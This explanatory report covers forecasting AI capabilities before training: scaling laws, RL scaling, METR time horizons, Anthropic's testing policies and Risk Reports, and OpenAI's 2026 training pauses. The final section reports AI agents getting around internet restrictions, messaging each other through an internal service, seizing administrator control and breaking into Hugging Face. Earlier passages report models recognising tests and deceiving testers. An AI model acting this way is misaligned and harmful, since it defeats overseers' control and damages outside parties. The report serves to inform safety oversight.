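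A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives 4.61. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text. Perplexity is a closely related score, which OpenAI's chief scientist wants all AI labs to adopt as a common measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

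Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, though it never reaches zero, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text they haven't read. A larger model can store more patterns, and more data lets it learn rarer ones. It learns the most common patterns first, so each further increase in compute helps less than the last. Loss is also an average over all the text, which smooths out sudden changes. A model may learn to add three-digit numbers quite abruptly, but sums make up a tiny share of the text, and the model learns thousands of other skills at other times.

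### From small runs to a large one

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, most of them small, and fitted a formula (a "scaling law") to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs:

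- E = 1.69 is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A = 406.4 and α = 0.34 determine how much loss the model's limited size adds.
- B = 410.7 and β = 0.28 determine how much loss the limited data adds.

To forecast a large run, a company estimates the constants from cheap runs and then puts in the N and D it plans to use. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions:

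L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.94.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. With ten times the compute, N and D can therefore both grow by √10, or about 3.16, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 0.0564 + 0.1182 ≈ 1.86.

Using ten times the compute would raise the probability that the model typically assigns to the right next token from 14.4% to 15.5%. The calculation doesn't indicate whether the larger model could, for example, break into a bank's computers.

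Model designers at these companies use the formulas mainly to decide how to use a compute budget that is already set, often after someone else has ordered the chips. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that developers often know this budget in advance and can usually train a very large model only once. An influential 2020 study had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as an earlier model called Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on over four times the data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

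Developers also have to choose the length of a run before it starts. During training, engineers gradually shrink the adjustments to the model's parameters, on a schedule that should end when the run does. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model was noticeably worse if the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. With that kind of schedule, a company that halts a run halfway gets a worse model than if it had planned a run half as long.

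### How far the formula can be trusted

Some of the constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published graph and refitted the constants. They found that the original paper's fitting software had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded β too much. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these, ten times the compute lowers the loss in the example from about 1.97 to 1.92, a drop about a quarter smaller than with the original constants.

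The corrected formula supports the original practical advice, which was to use around 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used that ratio, and Hoffmann and colleagues had also found it by two other methods. The best ratio also changes little with size. According to a derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), it varies with compute to the power (α − β)/(α + β), and α and β are nearly equal. With the corrected constants, ten times the compute lowers the ratio by only about 6%. The original paper's stated uncertainty is more worrying for anyone relying on a forecast. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such narrow margins would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

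A formula can also fit past runs well but predict new ones badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test on Hoffmann and colleagues' own data. Researchers fitted the formula only to the runs that used less compute, then used it to predict runs with up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in compute widened.

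Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned the hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. When they tried four combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Even then, they warn, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate to larger models. A big company can afford such thorough tuning, so its private forecasts of loss are probably better than most published ones.

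### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI had already reported an accurate forecast over a much wider gap. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a simpler formula, L = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI used only runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code. It had trained the small models by the same methods as GPT-4 and designed its software to behave predictably at every size, which probably explains much of the success. But this is a single forecast that OpenAI chose to publish, so it may not be typical.

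OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python programs, using training runs with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The 15 missing problems matter more to a safety reviewer than the rest. OpenAI's method extrapolates from how often small models succeed, so it works only for problems that they solve at least occasionally. It therefore can't forecast an ability that no earlier model had, which would be the most worrying kind.

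Extrapolating a trend can also produce a wrong forecast. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed the trend, though anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have expected it to fail.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after the run started, without using any partial results. It registered the HumanEval forecasts before training ended, using only information from before the run. OpenAI could therefore have made these forecasts by the day the run started, but they don't show that the people who approved the run had seen any forecast of GPT-4's abilities.

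### Why test scores are harder to forecast than loss

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to the wrong answers. Those probabilities affect the score, but loss depends only on the probability given to the right token. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most probable wrong answer 12%, so it gets the question wrong. A larger model gives the right answer 20%. It gets the question right if the wrong answer has risen to 15%, but not if it has risen to 25%. The loss on the right answer improves by the same amount in both cases, so a forecaster who knows only the loss can't tell which will happen.

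Long tasks also make forecasting difficult. Suppose an AI agent has to get 20 steps right in a row and can't correct its mistakes. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it finishes about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden leap in what the agent can do. Real agents often notice their mistakes and try again, which makes the relationship less extreme but harder to calculate.

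Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that test scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely. Some of the other 61% may still be predictable if they follow a more complicated curve, but a forecaster would need to know the shape of that curve before seeing the large model's score.

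Encouragingly, models with the same loss seem to have the same abilities, even if their size and design differ, according to earlier research that Lourie, Cho and colleagues summarise. But this holds only if the models learned from the same data, and companies keep changing their data, partly to give new models new abilities. Even with the same data, researchers must train one model to a given loss before they can find out which abilities a model with that loss has.

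### Forecasting agents

Since loss is such an incomplete guide, some forecasters extend trends in the scores themselves. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of doing this on 38 existing models. They fitted each method to older models, predicted the scores of the best newer ones on six tests, and measured the error. Two methods went straight from training compute or release date to the score. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, which was either a rating based on users' votes (Elo) or a single number that summarises a model's results on many tests. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

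| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through the Elo rating | Through the summary of other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

An error of 8 points is small enough to be useful for planning, but the best method starts from the release date, so it forecasts how good the best model will be by a given month, whichever company builds it. That forecast would be of very little help to someone deciding whether to start a particular run or double its size.

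Pimpale and colleagues then forecast how well agents would do in January 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, they expected 54% for a model with simple tools and 87% for one with the best tools. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they expected 55% and 66%. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast for the best tools was a little high but fairly close for one made a year ahead.

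The gap between the two forecasts for each test matters because part of what a model can do depends on software that people may write after its training has ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored around 33% on SWE-Bench Verified with the researchers' simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones, though its weights were the same.

### Forecasts of task length

METR measures agents on a different scale, based on how long tasks take human experts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that time for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then finds the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours, regardless of how long the agent itself takes.

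Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters can extend the line, but they have to choose which line. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling time as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the faster rate. In late 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. A company planning a model for a year later would have forecast

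5 × 2^(365/196) ≈ 18 hours

from the slower trend and

5 × 2^(365/131) ≈ 34 hours

from the faster one. The confidence interval alone stretches the second forecast from 24 to 53 hours.

Recent forecasts have mostly been too low. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that several leading models of 2025 reached METR's predicted task lengths one to three months early. In January 2026 a forecaster who now works at METR predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. About a month later, the same forecaster's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, in Planned Obsolescence, called this much too conservative. METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and the forecaster now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

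That estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On the faster trend, a model released two and a half months after Opus 4.5 would have reached about 7.5 hours, which is well inside the interval, so the measurement alone didn't prove that the trend had broken. The forecaster also relied on other evidence, such as agents that had written a web browser or a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

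By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. A company that forecast a 50-hour horizon for its next model would therefore have no reliable way to check the forecast. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, finds that human time is a good guide overall to how difficult tasks are for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Doubling the horizon may therefore represent a bigger advance at some lengths than at others.

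### Why reinforcement learning weakens the forecast

All the forecasts of loss concern pre-training, but a growing share of a model's abilities comes from the RL that follows. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which it trained with RL, in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's general index of ability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A forecaster who extended the slower trend for two years would have been 16 points too low, which is more than the gap between o1-mini, one of those first models, and o3, which OpenAI released seven months later.

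*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning (RL) for its R1-Zero model as on pre-training, and that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. If a company can still multiply its RL compute after pre-training, launching the pre-training run does not settle what the model will be able to do.

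Khatri and colleagues wanted to make RL as predictable as pre-training. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute, M is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. (A and B mean different things in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.) The model improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears the ceiling.

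The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run and accurately predicted the next 50,000. They did the same for a larger model, extrapolating from 16,000 hours to 45,000. But they were only extending runs that had already begun, by a factor of two or three, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs ten thousand times smaller. They also tested the model on the same kind of problems it was trained on. Such a forecast can help someone decide whether to extend an RL run, but it comes months too late to help decide whether to start pre-training.

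The ceiling also depends on technical choices that a company may not have made by then. Khatri and colleagues, who described the state of RL research as "more art than science", raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% by making one calculation in the model's last layer more precise. They also found that some methods that looked better with little compute turned out worse with a lot.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a curve that levels off with a simpler one, on which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the existing data almost perfectly. Predictions for up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. Coding is closer than mathematics to the abilities that worry safety staff, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. At larger amounts of compute, the two curves must diverge, because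 only one levels off. The levelling off usually becomes visible only late in a run, so a developer may have to do most of the training to find out where performance levels off.

All these methods assume that the way companies train models will keep changing at roughly its usual pace. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in November 2026 that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. Such a breakthrough would make curves fitted to older training methods much less useful.

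### What a decision-maker can know on launch day

When a large pre-training run starts, a well-prepared team can forecast the final loss for its leaders within a fairly narrow margin. It can also estimate scores on familiar tests, with errors of perhaps 10 points, and give a wide range for the length of task the best agents will manage by the time the model is ready. It can't reliably tell them whether the model will have a dangerous ability that its predecessors lack, or how much RL will add to its abilities.

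This makes OpenAI's rule about models it forecasts will become "Critical" hard to apply to pre-training. An honest forecaster can rarely be confident that a model will reach that level, or that it won't. If the rule blocks only runs that are confidently forecast to reach Critical, almost every run will go ahead, but if it requires confidence that a model will stay below Critical, few frontier runs will. Leaders, rather than forecasters, therefore have to decide how much risk to accept without knowing what the model will be able to do.

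They can, however, make the decision in stages. The loss forecast predicts when the model's loss will fall below that of any earlier model, so they could require staff to stop at that point and test a saved copy. They could also approve pre-training and RL separately, and ask for a new forecast once the first part of the RL run has produced a curve to extend. They would then begin each stage with better information than the last, though this would not reduce the risk of theft.

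A reviewer should also ask how accurate the team's earlier forecasts were. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts of various abilities before large training runs began, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. If the team kept such forecasts with the eventual results, the reviewer could see how often its models had turned out more or less capable than it expected.

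## What is known about a model's dangers before and during training?

A model's danger depends on its abilities, how it behaves, and who can get a copy of it. For example, a model that can find flaws in software is much more dangerous if it also ignores instructions or if someone steals it. Nobody can test a new model for any of this when pre-training starts. The people approving the run have tests of the previous model, trends extended from older models, results from smaller runs, and their staff's judgement.

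### The evidence on launch day

Tests of the previous model are the most concrete evidence, but a company can misjudge even a model it already has. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the past risk that its models might have helped people make known chemical or biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It did so after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens conversations for dangerous requests. Anyone who approved a training run during those months because they expected the next model to be only a little riskier than the last would have started from too low an estimate.

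Smaller runs mostly help to forecast loss, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning (RL) that follows. Small models are an even weaker guide to behaviour, since a model incapable of deceiving its testers can't show whether a larger one would. One limitation Anthropic lists in its August *Risk Report* (2026) is that a model's relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

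Even so, a company could assemble a good part of a safety argument before a training run. In the same document, Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that its models have no severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that they would pursue in almost any setting. The reasons are its experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and alignment tests of the models themselves. Only the alignment tests require a trained model, but Anthropic considers the other reasons weaker on their own. It concludes from the training experiments, and from the examination of its methods, only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", but from all four reasons together that it is "very unlikely".

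Where other evidence is lacking, developers rely on staff judgement, which can be poor evidence. For its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed employees about their use of its models and cited the results in assessing the risk from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the survey's wording was a problem, and METR's own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal well before it could do all of it. By November, METR thought this was happening.

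### Effective compute and the sixfold buffer

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic tried to turn tests of one model into a rule for training the next. The policy measured the distance between models in effective compute, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) defines as training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and designs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses three times the compute with methods that have become three times as efficient. Its effective compute rises ninefold, so the new model should be about as good as one trained by the old methods with nine times the compute.

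Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also had to test every three months, to catch improvements made after pre-training. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning while a model was still at least a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level, so that training could continue safely during testing.

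Suppose the last model came just short of setting off the warning. The dangerous level is then six times that model's effective compute. Anthropic now starts a 122-day run that will end at ten times, with the total growing by the same amount each day:

- The new model reaches 4× on day 49, when the tests are due.
- It reaches 6×, the dangerous level, on day 73.

Staff have 24 days to finish the tests and decide whether to stop. If the buffer were fourfold, like the testing interval, they would have no time. The buffer is also an estimate, and if the real distance to the dangerous ability is only threefold, the model acquires it around day 37, 12 days before testing is due to start.

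Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, explaining in its changelog that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Staff instead had to give "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would change a model's results on the same tasks. The change more honestly reflected what anyone knew, but it removed a figure that a reviewer could have used to stop a run.

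The same revision kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said the three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been testing thoroughly. In its example, progress rises ninefold each year, so six months brings a threefold increase, well within the old buffer. If progress is twice as fast, which Anthropic defines as an 81-fold rise each year, six months brings a ninefold increase, more than the buffer allows. The fourfold trigger would prompt testing sooner, but only for gains the company can measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) uses calendar time for improvements after pre-training because Anthropic had no metric for them.

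Version 2.1 had two useful features for anyone deciding on a run. First, if Anthropic couldn't show that a fully tested model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Second, the policy used an easier ability as an early warning for a harder one. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic considered it safe to assume that the model couldn't automate AI research. The best models passed this level some time ago, so it no longer works as an early warning.

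In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole scheme with Risk Reports every three to six months. It no longer has to stop and test during a training run when effective compute grows by a set multiple.

### Testing a model while it trains

During training, engineers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, mainly so they can restart after a hardware failure. Staff can test these copies while training continues.

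Testing a model partway through pre-training takes some work. A half-trained base model continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so testers usually give a copy a short round of further training before testing it. They may also need to finish reducing the size of the copy's parameter updates, as engineers do at the end of a full run. If they skip these steps, they will probably underestimate what the model can do. During reinforcement learning (RL), the model already attempts tasks as part of its training, so developers get scores continuously, but only on the kinds of task it is being trained on.

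Anthropic has reported tests of this kind. Its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, describes testing six versions, from an early one with minimal fine-tuning to the one it released. Different versions were stronger in different areas, so testing only the last would have missed some of what the training could produce. The system card for Claude Opus 4, published three months later, reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found so much deception in an early version that it recommended against releasing that version even inside the company. Anthropic continued training and released a later version.

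These tests gave Anthropic information that no forecast could have provided, in time to change the model. But they took place after pre-training, when the weights were already worth stealing. There is much less public evidence that companies test for dangers halfway through pre-training, and none that a company has ended a pre-training run because of what it found.

### Why a failed test proves little

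Testing can confirm that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because the model may only have had the wrong instructions, poor tools or bad luck.

Take luck first. Suppose a model can carry out some attack in 3% of its attempts, and testers let it try 20 times. The chance that it fails every time is

0.97²⁰ = 54%,

so the testers will more often than not see no success at all. A criminal who can try 100 times has a 95% chance of at least one. (This assumes that each attempt is independent and that the criminal can tell when one has worked.) Even if a model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, by the usual 95% standard.

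More attempts reduce this problem but don't help with weak elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools or extra training. Anthropic's first policy set a figure of 1% of compute for this work, which would be nearly $4 million for a run costing $390 million. The 2024 revision instead required the company to match the effort of likely attackers. This standard is more sensible but harder to check, and attackers can keep improving their tools for years after the company finishes testing. The software around Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly doubled its score on one coding test.

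A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests by showing them a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have told them apart about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at it. Anthropic concedes in its August *Risk Report* that test awareness may be more common in its models than it believes, and in its policy it anticipates models that can "detect and manipulate testing".

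How much this weakens the evidence depends on what the model does once it has noticed. Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and that their test would expose the tendency 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to

0.10 × 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 1.1%.

If a dangerous model recognised the test half the time and behaved well whenever it did, the test would expose it only 45% of the time, and a pass would still leave a 5.8% chance that the model is dangerous. These figures are invented to illustrate how a clean result can be several times weaker as evidence than it appears. The error carries over into the next decision, because the people approving the next run will treat that result as their best evidence.

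### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

One danger concerns the pace of the company's research more than any single model. If AI helps to build better AI, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, and forecasts based on the old pace will be too low. Anthropic considers its threshold for this danger met if it can "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

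In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than double. METR, which had access to the private version, found that version less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the details. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private text that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

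In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and it faulted the public version of the report for playing down the evidence. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to detect in any measurement of research progress, but METR's complaint is fair because a reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further off than Anthropic itself did.

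The review was part of a larger project. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic showed the team scores for unreleased models and records of training compute. It also shared "forecasts of a future model's metrics", according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The team didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

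Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. The main evidence METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That score had been rising by 15 points a year and was now rising by 29, according to the Korean summary *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026).

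| Way of estimating the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9× |
| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4× |

Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the index alone isn't enough to tell whether the pace has doubled. METR also relied on evidence that readers can't see. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it allocates computing power. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would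 be ideal.

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, but the results are consistent with a doubling.

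Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, explains why. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year. To double the pace of progress, to 81-fold a year, while compute still grows only threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of the old progress in one. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the experiments don't grow any faster, then tripling the rate of discovery takes about 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times at the start, rising to perhaps ten as the easier ideas run out. Under this very simple model of research, employees could become ten times faster while the company's progress only doubled.

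Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic says the finding rests on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model didn't meet the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain, and Zinner points out that this judgment is consistent with the declaration.

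Anthropic has now formally declared a danger threshold met because of models it expected to build. A rule based on test results couldn't be triggered this way. Because the research threshold includes the word "expect", it is one of the few parts of Anthropic's policy that could affect a training run before it starts. But the declaration doesn't require Anthropic to delay any run, since the company promises delays only in certain competitive situations. The policy also requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold, but that requirement may not apply yet if no current model does.

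Later findings of this kind will probably depend even more on judgement. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic became less sure of its "low" rating for automated research because models had outgrown its best task-based tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

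### Nobody has published a scored forecast

No company appears to have published a forecast of a model's dangers before training it and then compared the forecast with the result. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 covered its loss and programming scores. The forecasts Anthropic showed METR are private, and the informal estimates that Anthropic's policy required from 2024 seem to be private too.

The nearest public example is Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this would also hold for future models within a stated scope. This prediction about models that didn't exist yet would be hard to check, because a very low risk usually leads to no incident whether or not the estimate was accurate.

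Outsiders' forecasts of the research speed-up are easier to check, and at least one was too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate was about two times, though the lowest figure that wouldn't have surprised the team was close to the top of Greenblatt's range.

A company that wanted others to be able to check its forecasts would also have to keep its definitions fixed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) set the research threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, when it excluded cases where AI was merely preventing a slowdown. Someone who had forecast in February a 20% chance of crossing the threshold by November couldn't be sure which version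 to score the forecast against.

With fixed definitions, even a short record of forecasts and outcomes would be informative. Suppose a safety team gave each of ten runs a 10% chance of crossing a threshold, and four crossed it. If the forecasts were accurate, four or more crossings would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so the next person asked to approve a run would know to distrust the team's 10%. Frontier pre-training runs are too rare to build this record quickly, but companies carry out many more rounds of RL and could start with those.

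## Who decided what in OpenAI's training pauses of 2026?

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice in 2026, in the summer, after its models attacked Hugging Face, and again in September. No other company's decisions to stop training are as well documented, because OpenAI published dated accounts of what it stopped, what it restarted and why. It disclosed much less about who made the decisions.

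### The warnings from May to early July

In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI traced the first signs of trouble to training runs in May. On 8 May, an AI agent received a task that unintentionally required internet access. The agent tried to get around the restriction on internet access and failed. Within a week, other agents were using an internal service to leave each other requests for files and information, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission.

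Around that date an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. In its account of those weeks, OpenAI didn't identify the team or say whether anyone considered stopping the runs. Some training evidently continued. The research agents that set up a new message channel on 8 July had trained during the weeks when the old one was open. They could plausibly have learned the habit then, because training reinforces whatever helps a model score well, though OpenAI didn't claim this. If they did, stopping the runs in May might have prevented some of what followed.

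A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and found that agents were passing messages through the internal service. The staff on call advised that stopping the test "was not required". The decision to continue is the only one from those weeks that OpenAI attributes to an identifiable group, though somebody else may have had the final say, since the staff only "advised".

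The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. Staff spent two days fixing the weaknesses they had found, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, as did the team that had seen it in May. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know that the board existed or realise what it meant that agents were communicating. OpenAI hasn't named whoever approved the restart. If it was those leaders, they probably thought their staff had fixed a software flaw, and didn't know that models had been cooperating for weeks to escape their restrictions.

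Others in the company knew more. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain, and two more had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring during tests. Many researchers seem to have learned the extent of the problem only afterwards. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI company Every, told Axios in August that researchers were worried because the problem was more widespread and had lasted longer than they first thought. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

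### The attack on Hugging Face

By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for material that would help them with their tests. Not For Private Gain counted about 700 agents that took part. Fortune reported that the models also got into four other services.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day it connected this activity to the attack, told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents. It informed the public on 21 July. Its monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, hadn't been running on these tests.

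OpenAI reached containment 23 days after the June alarm and 55 days after the first sighting in May. Nothing published so far shows an executive or director deciding during that time whether to stop the models. Many of the powers described in OpenAI's policies may have gone unused because nobody escalated the question.

### What OpenAI stopped that summer

News reports concentrated on a two-week pause, but OpenAI held back several kinds of work for different lengths of time. OpenAI described most of them on 18 August:

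- Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use internet-connected tools. OpenAI stopped these immediately after the attack. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided job by job what else could resume.
- RL on the newest models intended for release. OpenAI paused this for two weeks while it strengthened the security of its research systems and extended its monitoring.
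- The largest planned RL run, which OpenAI held back until 28 August.
- Work on Astra, its next major model, that didn't meet new security requirements. OpenAI began pausing this work on 7 August, and much of it was still waiting on 18 August.

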